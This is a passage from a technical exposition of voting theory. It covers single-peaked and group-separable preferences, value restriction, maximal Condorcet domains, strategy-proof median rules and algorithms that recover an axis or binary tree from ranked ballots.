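| a > b > c | yes | yes |
| b > a > c | yes | yes |
| c > b > a | yes | yes |
| b > c > a | yes | no |
| c > a > b | no | yes |
| a > c > b | no | no |

On the axis, b is a compromise that no voter ranks last. On the tree, some voters rank c above both a and b, and others rank it below both. For example, a and b might be two similar restaurants and c an evening at home.

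With three voters and three candidates, 48 of the 216 profiles are not single-peaked on any axis. The profiles that are not group-separable along any binary tree are those in which each candidate comes second once, and there are also 48 of them. Twelve profiles are neither single-peaked nor group-separable.

| | Group-separable | Not group-separable |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 132 | 36 |
| Not single-peaked | 36 | 12 |

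The 12 profiles that are neither single-peaked nor group-separable are the 12 with a majority cycle. So for three voters and three candidates, every profile without a cycle has a suitable axis or a suitable tree, and most have both. This is no longer true with more voters. If three voters form a cycle and four others share the same ranking, the four outvote the three on every pair, so there is no majority cycle, but neither an axis nor a tree fits all seven voters.

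### How many axes and trees fit the same rankings

Suppose that one voter ranks a > b > c > d. This ranking is single-peaked on eight axes, which Ballester and Haeringer list in full. To count the trees, note that the root must cut the ranking into an upper and a lower part. There are three places to cut:

- A cut after a leaves b, c and d in the lower part, and there are two ways to divide these three further.
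- A cut after b leaves two pairs, each of which can divide in only one way.
- A cut after c leaves a, b and c in the upper part, and again there are two ways to divide them.

This gives 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 trees, if trees that differ only in which side is on the left count as the same. The same method gives 14 trees for five candidates and 42 for six, which are Catalan numbers. The number of axes for one ranking only doubles with each new candidate, so there are more trees than axes from six candidates onwards, with 42 trees to 32 axes for six candidates and 4,862 to 512 for ten.

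Additional voters narrow down the axis and the tree in very different ways.

| Rankings in the profile | Axes that fit | Trees that fit |
|---|---|---|
| a > b > c > d | 8 | 5 |
| a > b > c > d and d > c > b > a | 2 | 5 |
| a > b > c > d and b > a > d > c | 4 | 1 |

If two voters have opposite rankings, only one axis and its mirror image fit both, but any tree that fits one ranking also fits the other, because reversing the choice at every branching reverses the whole ranking. As Ballester and Haeringer note, a group-separable profile therefore remains group-separable when any of its voters' rankings are reversed. Single-peaked profiles do not have this property. If one voter ranks a > b > c and two rank b > c > a, the axis a, b, c fits. If one of the two then reverses their ranking to a > c > b, each candidate comes last once, so no axis fits.

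The ranking b > a > d > c is much more informative about the tree. A voter with this ranking agrees with the first voter that a and b rank above c and d, but reverses the order within each pair. Only the tree that separates a and b from c and d at the root fits both rankings.

An election with more than one voter can also be both single-peaked and group-separable. *Properties of Position Matrices and Their Elections* (Boehmer, Cai and colleagues, 2023) gives an election that fits both the axis c, a, b, d and the tree ((a, b), (c, d)). The four rankings that fit both put a and b in the top two places and c and d in the bottom two, with each pair in either order.

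### Balanced and caterpillar trees

Axes with the same number of candidates differ only in the candidates' names, but trees can also differ in shape. Two extreme shapes receive the most attention. The height of a tree is the largest number of branchings on any path from the root to a candidate. A balanced tree has the smallest possible height, about log2 m for m candidates. A caterpillar tree, in which every branching has a single candidate on at least one side, has the largest possible height, m − 1.

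With four candidates, the root of a balanced tree separates a and b from c and d, and one more branching on each side separates the pair. This tree has height 2. A caterpillar tree splits off one candidate at a time. The root separates a from b, c and d, the next branching separates b from c and d, and the last separates c from d. This tree has height 3.

Both trees admit eight rankings, but the rankings are not the same:

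- Balanced tree ((a, b), (c, d)): abcd, abdc, bacd, badc, cdab, cdba, dcab and dcba.
- Caterpillar tree (a, (b, (c, d))): abcd, abdc, acdb, adcb, bcda, bdca, cdba and dcba.

On the balanced tree, a and b are always ranked next to each other, as are c and d. On the caterpillar tree, a is always first or last, and b is always first or last among the other three. Kraiczy and Elkind call a candidate in first or last place "polarizing". A caterpillar tree requires one candidate who is polarizing for every voter, then another once the first is removed, and so on.

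To build a ranking on a caterpillar tree, the voter takes the candidates in the order in which the tree separates them and gives each one either the highest or the lowest place still free. If the tree separates a, b, c and d in that order, the voter builds the ranking a > c > d > b by putting a at the top, b at the bottom, c in the higher of the two remaining places and d in the place left over. To build a single-peaked ranking, the voter instead fills the places from the bottom up and chooses at each step which end of the axis to take the candidate from.

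The shape also determines how many rankings put each candidate first and how many put each candidate last. Each cell in the table gives these two numbers in that order.

| Structure | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axis a, b, c, d | 1 and 4 | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 | 1 and 4 |
| Balanced tree | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Caterpillar tree | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

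Voters have the most freedom on an axis when their favourite is in the middle, and on a caterpillar tree when it branches off early. A voter who likes a best has made one of the tree's three choices and can still make the other two either way, but a voter who likes d best has made all three. The two numbers in each cell are equal for the trees because the reverse of every allowed ranking is also allowed.

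With eight candidates, a balanced tree has height 3 and a caterpillar tree has height 7. With a thousand, the heights are 10 and 999. The height affects how fast an algorithm can solve voting problems on the tree.

Definitions of balance differ slightly when the number of candidates is not a power of two. *Nearly Group-Separable Elections* requires every candidate to be at the same distance from the root, which is possible only for powers of two. Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains*, allow the distances to differ by one. Neither definition covers every tree of the smallest possible height. With five candidates, for example, the root might separate one candidate from the other four, which then divide evenly. This tree has height 3, the minimum for a binary tree with five leaves, but one candidate is at distance 1 from the root and the rest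 are at distance 3.

Most trees with many candidates are neither balanced nor caterpillar. The tree of six cities has height 4, while a balanced tree for six candidates has height 3 and a caterpillar tree has height 5. Binary trees with six leaves have six possible shapes, and each shape gives a different group-separable domain, ignoring candidates' names. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* compares these six domains with those that satisfy the condition on triples. On six candidates, 12 essentially different domains have a never-second candidate in every triple and admit no further ranking without allowing majority cycles. Only half of them are group-separable, so the exceptions that Inada's 1969 correction addressed are not rare.

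### Why majorities cannot form a cycle

In a group-separable profile, if a majority prefers x to y and a majority prefers y to z, then a majority prefers x to z. The proof depends on which of the three candidates the tree first separates from the other two.

- If it separates x first, each voter ranks x above both y and z or below both. The voters who prefer x to y are therefore the same people as those who prefer x to z, and they are a majority.
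- If it separates z first, the voters who prefer y to z are the same people as those who prefer x to z, so they are again a majority.
- If it separates y first, each voter ranks y above both x and z or below both. Since x beats y, a majority ranks y below both. Since y beats z, a majority ranks y above both. These two majorities would have to share a voter, which is impossible, so this case cannot arise.

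The argument does not require an odd number of voters. Strict majority preference is transitive for every n, and there can be no cycle.

When n is odd, we can also use the tree to find the Condorcet winner. Starting at the root, we count how many voters rank each side first and move to the side with the majority. We repeat this at each branching until one candidate remains. This candidate beats every opponent because, at the branching that separates the two, a majority ranks the winner's whole side above the opponent's.

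If the fifth voter, with the ranking N > L > M > B > C > A, joins the four in the city example, Europe wins the first count 3–2. The south then beats Bergen 3–2, and Nice beats the Iberian Peninsula 4–1, so Nice is the Condorcet winner. At the two remaining branchings, Madrid beats Lisbon 3–2 and Calgary beats Austin 3–2. The five majorities give the ranking N > M > L > B > C > A. No voter holds this ranking, but it is consistent with the tree because it results from one choice at each branching.

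All the voters take part in every count, including those whose side lost an earlier one. This matters in the following profile on the caterpillar tree (a, (b, (c, d))):

- voter 1: a > d > c > b
- voter 2: b > d > c > a
- voter 3: c > d > b > a

Voters 2 and 3 reject a at the root. Voters 1 and 3 reject b at the next branching, and voters 1 and 2 then choose d over c. Candidate d is therefore the Condorcet winner, although no voter ranks it first. With an odd number of voters, this cannot happen when preferences are single-peaked on an axis, because the winner is then the median voter's favourite. To find the winner on a tree, a committee needs its members' choices at each branching on the path from the root to the winner, not just their favourites. For eight candidates, this takes three counts on a balanced tree and at most seven on a caterpillar tree.

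### Ties with an even number of voters

With an even number of voters, the vote at a branching may be tied. Following either side then leads to a weak Condorcet winner. In the original city example with four voters, the votes between the continents, between the two North American cities, and between northern and southern Europe are all tied 2–2. Nice beats Madrid and Lisbon 3–1. The weak Condorcet winners are therefore Austin, Calgary, Bergen and Nice.

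As with single-peaked preferences, ties can prevent the majority relation from giving a full collective ranking. Suppose one voter ranks a > b > c and another ranks c > a > b. Both rankings fit the tree ((a, b), c). Both voters prefer a to b, but c ties with both a and b, so no collective ranking matches the results.

Elkind and colleagues state that the weak majority relation ("beats or ties") of a group-separable profile is transitive. The two voters above show that this is false for even n, since b ties with c and c ties with a, but b loses to a. The city example also contradicts the statement, because Madrid ties with Austin and Austin ties with Nice, but Madrid loses to Nice. Elkind and colleagues argue by repeatedly removing a weak Condorcet winner. This produces an order in which each candidate beats or ties all the later ones, such as a, b, c for the two voters, but such an order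 can exist even when the weak relation is not transitive.

Weddepohl's version of the result includes the necessary qualification. Under condition F, the majority relation on three candidates is consistent if the voters who are not indifferent among all three cannot be divided into two groups of equal size. An odd number of such voters guarantees this.

As on an axis, a chair can break ties with a fixed ranking, but here that ranking must be consistent with the same tree. In the two-voter profile, a chair who ranks c > b > a produces the collective ranking c > a > b. A chair who ranks b > c > a puts c second, which the tree does not allow. The result is a cycle, because a beats b on the voters' ballots and the chair's ranking makes b beat c and c beat a.

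## Which restrictions prevent majority cycles and strategic voting

Single-peaked and group-separable preferences rule out majority cycles in similar ways. Of any three candidates, the one in the middle of the axis never comes last among the three, and the one that the tree separates from the other two never comes second. In 1966 the economist Amartya Sen combined such conditions into a more general one, value restriction. A profile is value-restricted if every set of three candidates contains one who never comes first, never comes second or never comes last among the three in any voter's ranking. The candidate and the position can differ from one triple to the next.

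### Why value restriction prevents cycles

The six rankings of three candidates fall into two groups:

- a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b
- a > c > b, c > b > a and b > a > c

Within each group, every candidate comes first once, second once and last once. If three voters each hold a different ranking from the same group, their preferences produce a majority cycle.

A profile is value-restricted on a, b and c exactly when it lacks at least one ranking from each group. If b never comes last, for instance, the profile lacks c > a > b from the first group and a > c > b from the second. Conversely, if the profile lacks one ranking from each group, the two missing rankings have exactly one candidate in the same position. No other ranking puts that candidate there, so the candidate never takes that position in the profile.

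Suppose that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. As in the proof for an axis, any two of these majorities share a voter, so the profile contains all three rankings of the first group (abc, bca and cab) and is not value-restricted. With an odd number of voters, value restriction also excludes longer cycles. If a beats b and b beats c in a longer cycle, then either c beats a, which makes a cycle of three, or a beats c, and we can shorten the cycle by leaving out b.

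Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik showed in 1969 that value restriction is, in one sense, as permissive as such a condition can be. If each voter chooses freely from the same list of rankings, a list that never allows a cycle must satisfy value restriction. Suppose the list contains all three rankings of the first group. If two of five voters choose a > b > c, two choose b > c > a and one chooses c > a > b, then a beats b by 3–2, b beats c by 4–1 and c beats a by 3–2. A cycle also arises for any odd number of voters n = 2k + 1 from three upwards when k voters choose each of the first two rankings and one chooses the last.

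This result concerns lists of rankings, not single profiles. A profile that is not value-restricted can still have no majority cycle. For example, if three voters' rankings form a cycle and four other voters share one ranking, the four outvote the three and there is no majority cycle. If the four abstain, the cycle appears, so only the number of voters with each ranking prevents it.

### Where the axis and the tree belong

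Every single-peaked profile has a never-last candidate in each triple, but some profiles with this property are not single-peaked. A profile in which one voter ranks a > b > c > d and another ranks d > b > c > a has the property, because two voters can put at most two of any three candidates last. If it were single-peaked, the voters' last choices, d and a, would be the ends of the axis. The first voter's ranking would then require the order a, b, c, d, but on that axis the second voter's ranking has a valley at c. Similarly, every group-separable profile has a never-second candidate in each triple, but Inada's correction showed that some profiles with this property are not group-separable.

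Nevertheless, no ranking can be added to the full list for a given axis or tree without violating value restriction. Each list already contains four different rankings of any three candidates, which is the most that value restriction allows, so an additional ranking would have to order every three candidates in one of those four ways. On an axis, such a ranking would have no valley, so it would already be on the list. On a tree, a ranking that mixed the two sides of some branching would place a candidate from one side between two from the other. This is not one of the four allowed orders, because the tree separates that candidate from the other two first. The new ranking therefore cannot mix the sides of any branching, so it is already on the list.

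Value restriction allows more profiles than single-peakedness and still guarantees a transitive majority relation when the number of voters is odd, so some theorists have concluded that single-peakedness is of little interest. Elkind and colleagues consider this a fair point if the only goal is to escape the impossibility theorems, but they argue that value restriction gives too little structure for many other purposes, such as computing which committee a voting rule elects.

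The variety of value-restricted lists supports this reply. In *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven*, Akello-Egwell, Leedham-Green and colleagues (2023) used a supercomputer to find every list of rankings that excludes cycles but would allow one if any ranking were added. Counting lists that differ only in the candidates' names as one, they found 3 for three candidates, 31 for four, 1,362 for five, 256,895 for six and 171,870,480 for seven. Of the six-candidate lists, Faliszewski and colleagues count only 40 in which every triple has a candidate who is never ranked last among the three, and one of these 40 comes from an axis. Only six of the six-candidate lists come from binary trees.

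Many of the other lists are strange. Some have only four rankings, and such lists exist for every number of candidates from three up. One list for five candidates has the same candidate in the same position in every ranking. A programmer who knows only that a profile is value-restricted therefore has little guidance on how to proceed, whereas an axis or a tree gives an order in which to work through the candidates.

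### The largest sets without cycles

A Condorcet domain is a set of rankings from which any odd number of voters can choose freely without creating a majority cycle. With m candidates, the rankings that are single-peaked on a given axis form a Condorcet domain of size 2^(m−1), and so do the rankings that are group-separable on a given binary tree. Johnson conjectured in 1978 that no Condorcet domain could be larger, but Abello and Johnson disproved this in 1984. John Craven proposed the conjecture again in 1992, unaware of both the original and the counterexamples.

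Peter Fishburn's alternating scheme allows more than 2^(m−1) rankings with just four candidates. It fixes an order of the candidates and restricts the middle candidate of each triple. If that candidate is in an even place in the order, it may never be ranked first in the triple, and if it is in an odd place, it may never be ranked last. With the order a, b, c, d, b never comes first among a, b and c or among a, b and d, while c never comes last among a, c and d or among b, c and d. Nine rankings satisfy these conditions: abcd, acbd, acdb, cabd, cadb, cdab, cdba, dcab and dcba.

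| Candidates | All rankings | Largest Condorcet domain | One axis or binary tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 16 |
| 6 | 720 | 45 | 32 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 100 | 64 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 224 | 128 |

In 2022, Elkind and colleagues still listed the maxima for seven and eight candidates as unknown. The enumeration by Akello-Egwell and colleagues confirmed that Fishburn's scheme is optimal for seven candidates. For eight candidates the scheme gives 222 rankings, but Leedham-Green, Markström and Riis (2023), in *The Largest Condorcet Domain on 8 Alternatives*, proved by an exhaustive computer search that the maximum is 224. Only one domain reaches this size, up to renaming the candidates.

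For nine or more candidates, only bounds on the maximum size of a domain are known. Karpov, Markström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains*, found domains with 492 rankings for nine candidates and 3,155,366 for twenty. The latter is about six times the number of rankings that are single-peaked on a given axis. They observed that the largest domains tend to contain two big, overlapping domains with one candidate fewer, so they searched by combining such pairs and filling in the missing conditions.

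Another of Fishburn's methods extends these results to larger numbers of candidates. It takes a Condorcet domain and replaces one candidate, in every ranking, with a block of new candidates ordered according to another Condorcet domain. The number of rankings in the result is the product of the two domains' sizes. In the simplest case, each step replaces one candidate with a pair in either order, which doubles the number of rankings and builds a binary tree. Inserting the domain for twenty candidates adds 19 candidates and multiplies the size by 3,155,366, or about 2.198 per added candidate. Ran Raz proved in 2000 that the maximum size is also at most c^m for some constant c. Since m! grows faster than any c^m, the share of all rankings that even the largest Condorcet domains contain approaches zero as m grows.

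The number of rankings in a domain is a crude measure of how much freedom it leaves voters. In the 224-ranking domain, only four of the eight candidates can come first, whereas all eight can when preferences are single-peaked on an axis or group-separable on a tree. Faliszewski and colleagues instead measure the average swap distance from a random ranking to the nearest permitted one. By this measure, some group-separable domains with 128 rankings represent the possible opinions better than the domain with 224. With six candidates, the caterpillar tree's domain, which has only 32 rankings, does best of all 256,895 domains.

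### What singles out the axis

In a theorem published in 2018, Puppe identified three properties that single out the axis among Condorcet domains:

- Every candidate comes first in at least one ranking.
- The domain contains two opposite rankings.
- The domain is connected, meaning that one can get from any ranking to any other by exchanging neighbouring candidates, one pair at a time, without leaving the domain.

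In any Condorcet domain with these properties, all rankings are single-peaked on a common axis. If no further ranking can be added without allowing a cycle, the domain contains every single-peaked ranking on that axis.

To see why, take one of the two opposite rankings as the axis, and let x, y and z be any three candidates in that order along it. Among these three, one ranking puts x first and z last, the other puts z first and x last, and both put y second. Value restriction therefore leaves only four possibilities: x is never second, z is never second, y is never first or y is never last.

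Because the domain is connected, x must get from first place to last through exchanges that each move it by at most one place, so x is second in some ranking. The same holds for z. Since y comes first in some ranking, the only remaining possibility is that y is never last. This holds for every triple, so no ranking has a valley.

The rankings from a binary tree with three or more candidates have the first two properties but are not connected. On the tree ((a, b), c), for example, c can come first or last but never second, so it cannot move between them one place at a time. Fishburn's nine rankings are connected and include a > b > c > d and its reverse, but b never comes first.

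Puppe's conditions are plausible in politics, where every candidate may have supporters, voters at the two extremes may hold opposite views, and a series of small changes may lead from any opinion to any other. They are less natural when the options fall into distinct groups, such as cities on two continents, because a voter who changes their mind about which continent is better moves a whole block of cities in their ranking at once.

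### Electing the Condorcet winner

Excluding cycles also avoids the impossibility result of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The Condorcet rule, which elects the Condorcet winner, is strategy-proof on any domain in which every profile has one. Suppose a wins when everyone votes honestly, and a voter who prefers b to a submits a false ranking to make b win. A strict majority prefers a to b. The dishonest voter is not in that majority, so its members' ballots are unchanged. Candidate a therefore still beats b, and b cannot be the Condorcet winner.

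The same argument applies to groups. If every member of a group prefers b to a, none of them belongs to the majority that prefers a to b, so they cannot make b the Condorcet winner by lying together. For odd n, neither individuals nor groups can manipulate the Condorcet rule when preferences are single-peaked or group-separable.

The proof requires the reported profile to have a Condorcet winner, but it does not require a fixed axis or tree. Suppose three voters rank a > b > c, b > c > a and c > b > a. Candidate b wins. If the last voter instead reports c > a > b, the majority preferences form a cycle, and a committee that breaks cycles in favour of c would give that voter their first choice. Requiring ballots to be single-peaked on the axis a, b, c prevents this, because the false ballot ranks the middle candidate, b, last.

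Campbell and Kelly proved a converse for odd n. On the domain of all profiles with a Condorcet winner, the Condorcet rule is the only strategy-proof, non-dictatorial rule under which every candidate can win. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) gives a version for rules that may use chance. If the rule must also resist manipulation by groups, the Condorcet rule is the only one for even n as well. If n is odd and the rule must also handle any profiles without a Condorcet winner, only dictatorships meet the conditions.

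### Median rules with fixed votes

On a smaller domain, voters have fewer ways to lie, so more rules may be strategy-proof. In 1980, Hervé Moulin described a family of strategy-proof rules for preferences that are single-peaked on a fixed axis. Each rule combines the favourites of the n voters with n − 1 fixed votes chosen in advance, and elects the median of these 2n − 1 positions. He proved that these are exactly the strategy-proof rules that treat all voters alike and never elect a candidate when everyone prefers some other candidate.

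For example, suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 100 and three voters have the favourites 10, 20 and 60. The rule then needs two fixed votes.

| Fixed votes | All five votes in order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | 0, 10, 20, 60, 100 | 20 |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 10, 20, 60 | 10 |
| 100 and 100 | 10, 20, 60, 100, 100 | 60 |
| 30 and 40 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 | 30 |

With fixed votes at 0 and 100, the rule elects the voters' median favourite, who is also the Condorcet winner. It elects the lowest favourite if both fixed votes are at 0, and the highest if both are at 100. With fixed votes at 30 and 40, it elects a compromise that is nobody's favourite.

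Lying does not help a voter under any of these rules. If the outcome is below a voter's favourite, reporting a different number above the outcome changes nothing, and reporting one below the outcome can only lower it. The same holds in reverse for a voter whose favourite is below the outcome. But if the group took the average of the three numbers, which is 30, the voter who wants 60 could raise it to about 43 by reporting 100.

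Suitable fixed votes can approximate the average without this weakness. Elkind and colleagues describe a rule that spaces the fixed votes evenly, at 33⅓ and 66⅔ when there are three voters. If the voters' favourites are 10, 20 and 60, the outcome is 33⅓, close to the average of 30, and the voter at 60 cannot change it by reporting 100.

The fixed votes are the outcomes when voters are split between the two extremes. Suppose that three voters each want either 0 or 100, and the fixed votes are 30 and 40. The outcome is 0 if nobody wants 100, 30 if one voter does, 40 if two do and 100 if all three do. The rule's designer can choose the outcomes for the two divided cases, provided that more votes for 100 never lower the outcome, and these choices determine the outcome for every other set of favourites.

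Moulin's rules also work for even n, because the n voters' votes and the n − 1 fixed votes total 2n − 1, which is always odd, so there is a single median. If two voters want 10 and 60 and the fixed vote is 30, the outcome is 30. Moulin originally assumed that a rule depends only on the voters' favourites, but later work showed that every strategy-proof rule on this domain depends only on them if each option can win. If the rule may elect an option that everyone likes less than another, Moulin's formula needs n + 1 fixed votes instead of n − 1. Putting them all at 30 gives a rule that chooses 30 whatever the voters want.

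A domain without majority cycles may still allow fewer strategy-proof rules. If residents along a road each want a rubbish dump as far from home as possible, their reversed rankings are single-peaked, so strict majorities form no cycle. But Elkind and colleagues report that a strategy-proof rule on this domain can have at most two possible outcomes, the two ends of the road.

### Rules that reveal an axis

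Moulin's theorem starts from an axis and finds the strategy-proof rules. *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* (Bhattacharya and Pramanik, 2026) instead works from strategy-proof rules to the structure of preferences. Its result covers trees as well as lines. These trees have a candidate at every node, whereas the binary trees of group-separability have candidates only at the leaves. A ranking is single-peaked on a tree with a candidate at every node if the voter likes candidates less and less along every path away from the favourite.

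Each end point of the network has an extreme rule. The rule takes the voters' favourites and all the points on the paths between them, and elects the point closest to that end. On a line, the two extreme rules elect the leftmost and the rightmost favourite. On a network with three towns around a central junction, the extreme rule for one town elects the junction if some voters favour the second town and the rest favour the third, even though the junction is nobody's favourite.

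Bhattacharya and Pramanik consider any set of rankings in which every candidate comes first at least once. They prove that all the rankings are single-peaked on a given network exactly when every extreme rule on that network is strategy-proof. For a line, this means checking only two rules.

The politician who ranks 20 > 70 > 40 > 55 > 10 on the tax axis can gain by lying because this ranking has a valley. Suppose all the other members of parliament favour 40 per cent and the rule elects the highest favourite. An honest vote for 20 gives a rate of 40, but pretending to favour 70 gives a rate of 70, which the politician prefers. The general proof works the same way: for any ranking with a valley, let the other voters favour the candidate in the valley and choose the extreme rule that rewards an exaggerated vote. If there is no valley, exaggeration only moves the outcome further from the voter's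 favourite.

### Strategy-proof rules on a binary tree

No comparable characterisation appears to be known for group-separable domains. The closest result is in *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property* (Puppe and Slinko, 2015), which constructs many strategy-proof rules on every closed Condorcet domain. A domain is closed if it contains the majority ranking of any odd number of voters whose rankings belong to it. All the rankings consistent with a binary tree form such a domain. The paper leaves open whether its method finds every strategy-proof rule.

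The construction specifies, for each pair of candidates, which groups of voters are large enough to put one above the other. These specifications must be compatible. If every permitted ranking with x above y also has z above w, then any group that can put x above y must be able to put z above w. On a binary tree, this requirement links only the pairs that the same branching separates, so each branching can have its own threshold.

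In the city example with five voters, Europe beats North America 3–2 and Nice is the Condorcet winner. If Europe instead needed four votes to win, North America would win the first count and Calgary would beat Austin 3–2 in the second. Calgary would be elected although a majority prefers Nice to it.

A voter still cannot gain by lying, as long as ballots must fit the tree. Suppose a false ballot changes the winner from x to y. At the branching that separates x from y, the dishonest voter must have moved their vote from x's side to y's. Their true ranking therefore puts everything on x's side above everything on y's, so they prefer x to y and the lie has left them worse off. The argument also holds when n is even. A committee of four can break a two-two tie between the continents in Europe's favor and still have a strategy-proof rule, even though the tie leaves no Condorcet winner.

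## Finding the axis or tree behind a set of rankings

Many fast algorithms for single-peaked elections need the axis as input, but ballots contain only rankings. Peters, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Tree* that users of such algorithms typically have to construct the structure from the votes. Trying every axis is impractical, because ten candidates have 1,814,400 axes even if mirror images count once, and twenty have about 1.2 × 10^18. Elkind and colleagues warn that if the search is slow, users may do better to skip it and give the original voting problem to a general-purpose solver.

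An axis or tree can also be interesting in itself, because it summarises thousands of rankings in one diagram of the candidates. For example, it may show that voters treat two parties as neighbours although commentators consider them far apart.

### Rankings as rows of zeros and ones

In 1986, Bartholdi and Trick published the first polynomial-time method for finding an axis. A ranking is single-peaked on an axis exactly when its top t candidates are consecutive on that axis for every t. The method writes each of these top sets as a row of a matrix with one column per candidate, putting a 1 for each candidate in the set and a 0 for the others. An axis is then an order of the columns in which the 1s in every row are consecutive.

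Elkind and colleagues give an example with three voters:

- voter 1: e > d > b > c > a
- voter 2: e > d > c > b > a
- voter 3: d > e > c > a > b

Top sets with one candidate or all five can never have a gap, which leaves five different rows to check.

| Top set | Voters | Columns a, b, c, d, e | Columns a, c, e, d, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| {d, e} | 1, 2 and 3 | 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 0 |
| {b, d, e} | 1 | 0 1 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 |
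| {c, d, e} | 2 and 3 | 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| {b, c, d, e} | 1 and 2 | 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 1 |
| {a, c, d, e} | 3 | 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 0 |

With the columns in alphabetical order, the second and last rows have gaps. In the order a, c, e, d, b, no row has a gap, so this order is an axis for all three voters.

Fulkerson and Gross had already shown in 1965 how to find such an order of columns, and Booth and Lueker found a method in 1976 whose running time is proportional to the size of the matrix. The size of the matrix therefore limits the speed. The matrix has a row for each of the m top sets of each of the n voters, so it has m²n entries, while the profile has only mn. For 1,000 voters and 100 candidates, that means ten million entries instead of 100,000.

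The matrix also works when voters tie some candidates, since a tie only means fewer top sets. Fitzsimmons and Lackner (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates*, use it to handle rankings with ties in time proportional to m²n. They also prove that the problem becomes NP-complete if voters may leave pairs of candidates uncompared. If the axis is given, however, a polynomial-time algorithm can check whether such preferences fit it.

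### Placing candidates from the outside in

For complete rankings there is a faster method that needs no matrix. Doignon and Falmagne published an early version in 1994, and Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk reached linear time in 2008. The method fills the axis from its two ends towards the middle, using the fact that a voter's last choice must be at one end. On the three rankings above, it works as follows:

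1. Voters 1 and 2 rank a last and voter 3 ranks b last, so a and b are the two ends. Mirror images are equivalent, so we can put a on the left and b on the right.
2. Of the remaining candidates c, d and e, every voter ranks c last. It must therefore go next to a or next to b. Voter 1 ranks b above c and also ranks e above c. If c were next to b, it would lie between e and b, and voter 1's ranking would have a valley at c. So c goes next to a.
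3. This leaves d and e. Every voter ranks both of them above their future neighbours c and b, so neither order can create a valley.

The axis is therefore a, c, e, d, b or a, c, d, e, b.

The general rule for a middle round uses the two innermost candidates placed so far, l on the left and r on the right. Suppose x is some voter's last choice among the unplaced candidates. If any voter ranks r > x > l and prefers another unplaced candidate to x, x must go next to l, for the same reason that c had to go next to a. If any voter ranks l > x > r and prefers another unplaced candidate to x, x must go next to r. If all voters have the same last choice in the opening rounds, the method puts that candidate at the left end and continues until voters disagree about who is last.

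There is no axis if three or more unplaced candidates each come last for some voter, if the rule sends one candidate to both sides, or if it sends two candidates to the same side.

The method never has to undo a choice. Each round places every voter's lowest remaining candidate, so in the next round each voter ranks all the unplaced candidates above l or above r. If the rule sends no candidate to either side, every voter must rank all the unplaced candidates above both l and r. These candidates are then at the top of every ranking, and reversing their stretch of the axis keeps every top set contiguous, so either choice leads to an axis if there is one.

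Each round places at least one candidate and takes a fixed amount of work per voter, provided the program records where each voter ranks each candidate and keeps track of each voter's lowest unplaced candidate. The total running time is therefore proportional to mn, the size of the profile, as is the time needed just to read the rankings.

### All the axes that fit

We can find every suitable axis by generalizing the choice between d and e in the last round. All three voters rank d and e above everyone else, so the axis still fits if we reverse the stretch e, d. We can likewise reverse any group that every voter ranks above all the other candidates. Doignon and Falmagne proved that such reversals, applied to one suitable axis, produce all the others.

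Elkind and colleagues illustrate this with three voters and nine candidates. One suitable axis is h, g, f, b, c, d, e, a, i, and the voters' common top groups are {c, d}, {b, c, d, e}, {a, b, c, d, e, f, g} and the full set. Brackets around these groups give

[h [g f [b [c d] e] a] i].

We can reverse the contents of each of the four brackets independently, so 2^4 = 16 of the 362,880 possible orders fit. In the example with five candidates, the common top groups are {d, e} and the full set, which gives four axes, the two we found and their mirror images.

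The axis is therefore unique, apart from its mirror image, exactly when the full set is the only group of two or more candidates that all voters put on top. Adding one voter can make it unique. Suppose a fourth voter ranks c > a > d > e > b. This ranking fits the axis a, c, d, e, b but not a, c, e, d, b, where its top three candidates would have a gap at e. The four voters no longer share a top group smaller than the full set, so only a, c, d, e, b and its mirror image remain.

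### Cutting one voter's ranking to find a tree

To find a binary tree, we divide the candidates into two groups such that every voter ranks one whole group above the other. One group must therefore be the top part of the first voter's ranking, and the other the bottom part. With five candidates, this leaves four possible divisions instead of 15. We test these until we find one that works for every voter, then do the same within each group.

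Consider these three voters:

- voter 1: a > b > c > d > e
- voter 2: d > e > b > a > c
- voter 3: c > a > b > e > d

| Cut in voter 1's ranking | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a from b, c, d, e | ranks a fourth | ranks a second | no |
| a, b from c, d, e | ranks a and b in places 3 and 4 | ranks a and b in places 2 and 3 | no |
| a, b, c from d, e | ranks a, b and c last | ranks a, b and c first | yes |
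| a, b, c, d from e | ranks e second | ranks e fourth | no |

The root of the tree must therefore separate a, b and c from d and e. Among a, b and c, the voters' rankings are a > b > c, b > a > c and c > a > b. Cutting off a fails because voters 2 and 3 put it in the middle, but cutting off c works. The two remaining pairs can each split in only one way, so the tree is (((a, b), c), (d, e)). No axis fits these voters, since they rank three different candidates last.

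Inada's definition requires a suitable split for all 26 sets of two or more candidates, but the method split only four of them: the full set, {a, b, c}, {a, b} and {d, e}. These four are enough because any other set splits at the branching that first separates its members. For example, {b, c, e} splits at the root, which separates b and c from e.

When several cuts work, the method can use any of them. If it later finds a set that no cut can split for all voters, that set violates Inada's definition regardless of which cuts came before.

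The running time depends on the tree's shape. If every cut divides a group in half, the method goes through the rankings about log2 m times, taking roughly mn log2 m steps. If every cut removes only one candidate, as on a caterpillar tree, it goes through groups of size m, m − 1, m − 2 and so on, taking about m²n/2 steps.

### Clone sets

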